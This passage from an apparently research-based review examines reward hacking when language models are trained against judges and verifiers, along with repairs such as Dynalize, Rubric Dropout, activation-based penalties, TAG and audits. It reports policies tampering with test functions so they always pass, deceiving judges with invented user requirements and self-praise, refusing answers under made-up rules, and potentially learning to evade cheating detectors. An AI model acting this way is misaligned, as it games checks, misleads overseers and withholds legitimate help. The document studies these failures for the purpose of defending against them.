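Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the idea into a training objective. Vojnovic and Yun describe it as a game between two policies that each generate a response. A policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response, minus its penalty for moving away from the reference policy, plus its opponent's penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that does at least as well against itself as any other policy does against it. Without the penalty, no rival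 can beat this policy more than half the time. In the cycle above, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

With the penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies

π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) × e^(w(o)/β)

where π_ref(o) is the reference policy's probability of writing response o, w(o) is the probability that o beats a response drawn from π, and β is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary RLHF leads to the same formula with the reward in place of w(o). The difference is that w(o) depends on what the policy itself writes, so it changes during training.

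GRPO turns out to be close to this when it uses groups of two, because its advantages then depend only on which response has the higher reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that the part of the objective that depends on the rewards is the same as in Nash learning, apart from constants that don't matter. The penalties differ, because GRPO's has the same effect as a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Where training settles, the policy satisfies

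π(o) = π_ref(o) / (1 − m(o)/β)

where m(o) is the probability that o beats another response from the policy minus the probability that it loses. In very large groups, m(o) becomes the response's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO then takes account of the gaps between scores again, and the link with Nash learning is lost.

Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping and analyze only where training could settle, but their formula shows how little a bounded reward restrains a policy. Suppose the starting model uses a trick in 1% of its responses, and the judge prefers a response with the trick to one without it 60% of the time. In groups of two, with the penalty weight β at the commonly used value of 0.04, the policy settles at using the trick in 80% of responses. If the judge always prefers the trick, the share is 96%. A slight but consistent preference can have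 this large an effect because the penalty is so weak.

In large groups, the penalty also weakens as the policy settles on one kind of response. Vojnovic and Yun point out that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If a policy already uses a trick in most responses, the rewards vary less, which weakens the pull towards the starting model when the developer most needs it.

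The equilibrium also inherits the judge's mistakes. If the judge adds 2 points for flattery, a policy that always flatters beats one that doesn't unless the plain answers are much better, so the equilibrium policy flatters. Nash learning combines conflicting preferences into one policy, but its guarantee that no rival can win more than half the time holds only for the judge's preferences, which remain a proxy for what the designers want.

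Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. When preferences form a cycle, simple updates can move the policy from A to C to B and back to A. Vojnovic and Yun mention a method that converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, but that result does not cover GRPO with win rates in groups of eight or sixteen.

### Whether judges compare better than they score

The case for the fourth premise starts from human experience. Wang and colleagues argue that people find it easier to decide which of two similar images is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. Some evidence for language supports this. In Xu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar prompts, the pairwise judge agreed with people more often than the pointwise model did. Jia and colleagues found the opposite for creative writing, although their pairwise judge had much less training data.

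A judge with high average agreement may still be swayed by irrelevant features. To test this, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* which of two responses each of four open models preferred, using conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. Another model then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges compared the pair again, they preferred the rewritten response about 35% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the preference flipped only about 9% of the time. The rates were similar for all three styles and for judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

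The rewriting model may have improved some responses, so not every flip is a mistake. A low flip rate can also mean that a judge is insensitive, since one that gave every response a 5 would never flip. A second test partly answers this objection. Tripathi and colleagues asked the judges only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and used pairs in which both responses followed them all, so the correct verdict was a tie. The scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, but the pairwise judges declared a tie for only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option.

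This difference may be smaller in training. The paper's scoring method weights each possible score by its probability, which would almost never give exact ties, so the ties presumably come from rounded scores. Developers often train on unrounded scores because these distinguish between more responses. If flattery raises a score from 5.00 to 5.02, rounding removes the difference, but without rounding, GRPO turns it into advantages of +1 and −1 in a group of two. So a pointwise judge's resistance to style may depend on coarse scores, which also give less information about real quality.

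An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that direct comparison strengthened judges' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone. Its remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. This reduced the bias on a benchmark of misleading pairs and beat pointwise evaluation on MT-Bench. The result offers defenders of comparison some encouragement, because it suggests that the weakness comes partly from how the judge compares and that developers can reduce it.

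Judges also pick winners when they have little basis for a choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a 10-point scale. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of responses. The same judges still named winners when they had to choose, but their verdicts often changed when they repeated the comparison.

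If those changes are random, a policy can't exploit them, and repeated comparisons average them out. But repetition doesn't remove a stylistic preference, and when two responses are nearly equal in quality, even a weak preference for a confident tone can decide most of the comparisons. Defenders of comparison recommend it most for ranking such responses, which is also where style has the most influence in these tests.

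Tripathi et al. and Jeong et al. tested general-purpose models given only instructions, so their results may not apply to judges trained specifically for comparison. Neither study trained a policy against its judges.

### Constant answers and trained exploits

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how badly comparison can fail. They submitted a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction. They designed the text to confuse GPT-4, the judge on all three benchmarks in the table. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, while MT-Bench scores single answers from 1 to 10.

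| Benchmark | Format | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate corrected for length) | Pairwise | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | Pairwise | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score) | Single answer | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The text answered none of the questions, so a person comparing the answers would never have preferred it. It also worked on instructions that the researchers had not used to develop it. But constant answers consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so the judge was not vulnerable to every such attack.

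The result refutes the idea that seeing a genuine answer alongside a fake one is enough for a judge to notice the fake. It doesn't show that comparison is worse than scoring, because the null model did as well on MT-Bench. Defenders of comparison could reply that the researchers built the text deliberately, with many queries to GPT-4, and that a policy in ordinary training would be unlikely to find anything similar by chance.

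Later work weakens that reply. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether a policy can game win rates. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and used its preferences to train two pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B. One judge gave its verdict immediately and agreed with the gold standard on 90.0% of test pairs, while the other reasoned first and agreed on 94.8%. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against each judge, rewarding each response with its win rate against the rest of its group.

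The policy severely gamed the judge that gave immediate verdicts. That judge rated the policy highly against a fixed set of GPT-4o answers, but the gold standard did not. Pointwise judges that gave immediate scores had failed the same way at every size up to 14 billion parameters, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

The policy trained against the reasoning judge also did well by the gold standard, but it had learned to deceive the judges. Its responses misrepresented what the user had asked for and repeatedly praised themselves. On Arena-Hard-V2, a newer pairwise benchmark, the judge was GPT-4.1, which tended to accept the invented requirements as the user's own. The policy scored 90.8% there on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3.

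This trick works well in comparisons because an invented requirement that the response meets can also count against its rival. A policy trained against a pointwise reasoning judge instead learned to refuse to answer and make up a rule to justify the refusal. It scored 89.6% on creative writing in the same benchmark but only 39.1% on difficult prompts. The pairwise policy scored much higher on difficult prompts, perhaps because its trick was better suited to a pairwise benchmark, but its judge also had twice as many parameters.

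The researchers call their work on pairwise judges an initial investigation. It covers only one policy and two judges, partly because training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, so it can't show which format is easier to game. The results do show that a policy can learn to game win rates within its own group without anyone planting the exploit, and that the exploit can also work on a judge from another developer.

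Defenders' best reply is that comparison can still reduce gaming in some settings. When Wang and colleagues converted an image model's scores to win rates, the drift towards dark images weakened. When they added a second, pointwise reward for matching the written description, the images followed their descriptions slightly better (70.02 instead of 69.46 on UniGenBench) and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking, although ratings of image quality fell a little. They take this as a sign that comparison stabilises training even alongside a score that a policy could exploit. However, they tested a faulty judge only by reversing its verdicts at random. A test of gaming would instead make the judge consistently favour one irrelevant feature, then measure how quickly that feature spreads under scores and under win rates.

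## Repairs that change the reward or the update during training

Converting a judge's scores into win rates doesn't correct the judge's wrong preferences. Other repairs change what training reinforces during a run. They penalise new tricks, hide part of the rubric, punish responses that look like cheating, or audit some of the answers that a verifier accepted. All of them reduced gaming in the experiments reported for them, though by very different amounts. The main objection is that a policy blocked from using one trick may learn another.

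### Penalties for new habits

When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model to reject the tricks their counselling policy had learned, the next policy found mostly different ones. Their alternative, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and changes the reward during the run:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the response

The list grows and shrinks as follows:

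1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. Labels mark the responses with positive advantages, since those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. The model looks for bad habits among them and describes each as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A habit must appear in at least two groups.
3. A second check rejects rules that repeat an existing one. At most one new rule joins the list each time.
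4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list.
5. A rule leaves the list once no sampled response breaks it.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, losing half a point lowers a response's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%. A single habit therefore has little effect, but several together can outweigh a real difference in quality.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
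|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Story writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Story writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

PAR, the logistic reward of Fu and colleagues, prevented a late collapse but did not improve the best checkpoint. Dynalize raised the best score on both tasks. With its penalties, quality still fell after its peak, but the drop was a little under 40% as large as without them.

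About half of the counselling improvement came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rewards natural wording without stock phrases or templates. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The instructions for GLM 5.2 list formulaic openings and templated structure as typical tricks, so Baldo and colleagues partly aimed the method at what this criterion measures. GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks. Two other models confirmed the counselling result, but the writing result depends on GLM 5.2's grades alone.

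The penalties also build a language model's stylistic preferences into the reward. One of the 20 counselling rules penalises tentative phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which psychologists may have had good reason to prefer. Four others concern explaining why an exercise or technique works, so one reply could lose points several times for nearly the same habit.

Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared. Until a rule explicitly covered it, opening with "Okay" spread as quickly as it did without penalties. New habits also kept appearing, since the list gained six rules in the first 50 steps of the counselling run and six in the last 50.

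### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tests a method that needs no extra judge calls. The judge still grades every criterion, but at each step the program leaves a new random selection of them, usually 30% or 50%, out of the weighted sum. It leaves out the same criteria for every response in a group, so their rewards remain comparable.

Dropping criteria at random is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as starting every answer with a tidy summary to count as well organised. Suppose one response is 5 points ahead of its group's average on a single criterion, while another is 1 point ahead on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both responses lead by 2.5 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 5 or 0, while the second's is usually 2 or 3. The noisier signal should slow the learning of narrow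 tricks, though they still earn reward on average. The researchers present this only as an intuition.

Rubrics often repeat one requirement across several criteria. If three criteria are nearly the same, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears about half the time.

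The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded them on new prompts with different rubrics. These are the results for the largest model, with eight billion parameters:

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: best | HealthBench-Hard: steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: best | ResearchQA: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
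| 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores are similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. Without dropout, the score on ResearchQA, a set of science questions, fell 21.5 points from its peak. It still fell 16.4 points, about three quarters as much, when half of the criteria were dropped.

The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. Nearly every setting has a single run, but the researchers trained the four-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The paper reports that Block Dropout added 2.8 points here, but that figure uses the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each method reduces the gain to less than 1 point. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped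 in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

Dropout can't make up for a criterion that the rubric omits, because every random selection omits it too. It also doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge gives credit too easily on most criteria, it will do so on most selections.

### Penalising activations that resemble cheating

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for cheating in the policy's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained small models on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that runs the tests. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3.

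Without protection, the models rewrote the tests from the start, but their own code failed the checks they wrote. After about ten steps they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always passed. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, although Llama-3.2-3B did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to cheating sooner. A shortage of reward from honest solutions therefore seems to cause the return to cheating.

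To build a detector, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. One sentence in each pair describes taking a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference in activations across 60 of the pairs gives a shortcut direction, and a response's score is how far its activations lie along it. The score separated cheating responses from others with an AUC of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57.

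Their method, Advantage Modification, standardises these scores within each group to give a value z. The more effective of its two versions then changes the reward of every response with z above zero:

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here σ is the logistic function and α sets the strength. Despite the method's name, it changes the rewards, and GRPO then computes the advantages from them. (The paper says that the score comes from the prompt's last token. That would give every response in a group the same score, so it presumably comes from the response.)

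A small α may have no effect. Suppose two responses cheat and earn 3.5 each, while two honest failures earn 0.5 each, and z is 1 for the cheating responses and −1 for the failures. With α at 1, the reward for cheating falls to 0.94. This is still the higher reward, so GRPO still gives the cheating responses an advantage of +1. With α at 2, the reward falls to −1.62 and the advantage becomes −1. In the experiments with Phi-4-mini, the cheating rate was 84.0% with α at 1 and 24.9% with α at 2.

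With α at 2, no response with an above-average shortcut score can earn a positive reward, even if it is honest and correct, although the paper describes the adjustment as a discount. Even so, the method did surprisingly little harm when Phi-4-mini had no access to the tests. The model solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini in percentages. Wu and Tang measured cheating with access to the tests and problem-solving without it.

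| Training | Cheating rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the tests, no protection | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Shortcut direction blocked during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9 | 12.0 |
| No access to the tests | 2.5 | 15.2 |

The method also reduced the cheating rate on other models, from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. But the judge, a Claude Haiku model given only a general question about exploiting the evaluator, reduced cheating nearly as much on the two models where Wu and Tang tried it. Denying access to the tests worked best, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that this is usually simpler.

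### When useful rewards compete

A policy can also game a sum of rewards even when each reward measures something useful. Li and colleagues study the effect of adding a bonus, such as one for brevity, to a reward for correctness. Suppose guessing always gives a brief answer and is right 10% of the time, while careful work is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If each reward is worth 1 point, guessing earns 1.10 on average and careful work earns 1.01. They prove that in a simplified model of this kind, GRPO ends up with the easier reward wherever it starts.

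Giving brevity less weight can favor careful work over guessing, but GRPO can cancel the weights on hard prompts. With 0.9 points for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, careful work earns 0.83 and guessing 0.19. But if all eight responses in a group are wrong and only one is brief, GRPO gives the brief one an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so it should preserve a small weight, but the main experiments used it only with equal weights.

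The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the bonus only for correct answers:

reward = correct × (1 + brief) / 2

Both terms are 1 or 0, so a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a brief correct answer earns 1. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the results were as follows:

| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
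|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 |

TAG lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and made answers 44% shorter. Another test gave the extra reward to negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights were safe for Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.6% of problems. With the same weights, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time, but adding TAG raised its score to 49.4%. In a further test that combined all three rewards, Rubric Dropout failed to prevent the collapse. This was an unusual use of Rubric Dropout, because it normally keeps at least three criteria and would leave a list of three unchanged.

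TAG needs one reward that the developer can trust. To choose it, Li and colleagues do a short training run on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that gaming usually produces outputs that the starting model would almost never write. This rule chose correctness every time, but correctness in these experiments was checked against stored answers or unit tests, and the other rewards were very easy to game. A flawed verifier could also move the policy very little if the starting model already exploited the verifier's loophole often. TAG would then give both the main reward and the bonus to outputs that exploit the loophole.

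### Auditing accepted answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask whether a training program can correct for a flawed verifier without outside information. If the verifier accepts two answers to a prompt and only one is right, the rewards, probabilities and gradients in the training record are the same whichever answer is right. An update that makes one answer rarer improves the policy if that answer is wrong and harms it if it is right.

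Moya and colleagues prove from this that no algorithm limited to the training record can reliably detect wrongly accepted answers or be guaranteed to reduce them while preserving the correct ones. Adding a KL penalty or scoring more samples with the same verifier doesn't help.

The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be wrong, but a person or language model can often tell whether it is by reading it. Anyone who understands the train puzzles can see that "train0 is eastbound" is not a rule. Monitoring may therefore still work, but the monitor needs information that doesn't come from the verifier. Isomorphic perturbation testing provides such information by checking the answer against a renamed version of the problem.

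An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is correct, but cancelling the reward for audited cheats may not be enough. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a cheat always passes the verifier, and auditors check a random quarter of accepted answers. Cheating still earns 0.75 points on average, while honest work that succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.40. To make cheating the worse choice, the program would have to cancel the reward and subtract more than 1.4 additional points each time an audit caught a cheat.

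Moya and colleagues instead add a correction to the update itself. It lowers the probability of audited errors, after removing any part that would change how quickly the overall acceptance rate grows. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, all accepted answers are either correct or errors, so any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers. Suppose an ordinary update would raise the share of errors by 3 points and lower the share of correct answers by 1. If the correction moves 4 points from errors to correct answers, errors fall by 1 point and correct answers rise by 3. Acceptance rises by 2 points with or without the correction.

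One test of this correction used a 500-million-parameter model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were.

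Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the hint made one form of cheating easy. Making the audited examples of it less likely also makes the other examples less likely, which might not happen with varied errors. The planted hint and the small model also make this a favourable test. A developer could get accurate audits in mathematics or coding by using stronger tests or expert time, but experts in counselling or fiction may disagree about the correct label.

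### When one bias replaces another

A repair can look successful on a fixed set of responses and still fail when a policy trains against the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their length penalty made answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for every 20 tokens and 0.5 points for sounding certain. A 20-token statement of doubt then gains 1 point for length and forgoes the 0.5 points for certainty, so the policy keeps it. If the developer removes the length bonus, including the statement only lowers the score, and the policy learns to leave it out. Until then, the length bonus had outweighed the reward for certainty.

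A length penalty can also push a model toward overconfidence by itself. Under the milder penalty in the experiment, 4 points per 100 tokens, deleting a 20-token statement of doubt raises the reward by 0.8 points even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. The experiment can't show whether the overconfidence came from the penalty alone or also from such a preference.

Many repairs estimate how strongly a score depends on length in a fixed set of responses, then subtract the estimated effect from the score. On that set, the subtraction makes the estimated dependence on length zero by construction and leaves the dependence on other features unchanged, so the repair appears to have worked. Neither result is guaranteed for the responses of a trained policy, which differ from those in the set.

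Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. They also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. The repairs may have worked, but their tests could not have established whether they did.

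When a repair changes another irrelevant feature, they call the result a contaminated success if the true reward rises and bias substitution if it stays flat or falls. To tell these outcomes apart, they recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the repaired reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

Dynalize is clearly vulnerable to substitution, because each rule targets one habit and new habits kept appearing. But its rules come from the current policy's responses, where a substitute would show up, and benchmark quality improved. The evidence fits an imperfect success better than a failed repair. It also suggests that the search for new habits has to continue throughout training.

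Advantage Modification covers only tricks whose activations resemble those of the shortcut sentences. TAG blocks any trick that makes the answer wrong, but a bonus for brevity could still lead the model to drop a useful explanation from a correct answer. Rubric Dropout doesn't target a particular bias, so it has no single trick to displace, but a preference that affects the judge's verdicts on every criterion would still affect the reward whichever criteria were selected. Audits are the least exposed to new tricks because they check correctness itself, but a new trick goes unpunished until an audit catches an example similar enough to affect it.

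### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Once a detector affects the reward, training also optimizes the policy to evade it. Suppose honest work earns 0.3 on average, an undetected cheat earns 1, and the detector cancels the reward for 95% of ordinary cheats but only 20% of a rare variant. Ordinary cheating then earns 0.05 on average and the variant earns 0.8. If the policy samples the variant, training will make it common.

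Wu and Tang anticipated this problem and penalise only above-average shortcut scores, so that a response can't earn a bonus for an unusually low one. But the incentive remains, because GRPO compares responses within a group, and a cheating response that avoids the penalty gets a higher advantage than one that doesn't. If every response in a group cheats, those with below-average scores keep their full 3.5 points and training reinforces them. This could teach the policy to cheat in ways that the shortcut direction doesn't capture.

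Their results show no sign that this had become the main effect. They counted a response as cheating if it rewrote the tests, whatever its shortcut score, so fooling the detector can't explain the fall from 99.9% to 24.9%. However, training lasted only 200 steps. They also found that reinforcement learning barely changed the shortcut direction, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty, where nothing rewarded a low score.

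In Dynalize, a policy could similarly learn a version of a habit that the smaller judge doesn't detect. The larger model may detect it and write a new rule, which a fixed detector can't do, but a habit that both models fail to detect or favour will not be penalised. Another automatic judge helps only where it catches errors that the others accept, and the same limit applies to the two scores in STAR-GRPO.

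Developers can test for evasion by keeping a second detector, or a set of human audits, out of the training reward. If the training detector finds less cheating as training continues but the held-out check does not, the policy has probably learned to evade the training detector. Using the held-out check to choose between finished runs also favours policies that fool it, though much more weakly than training against it would.
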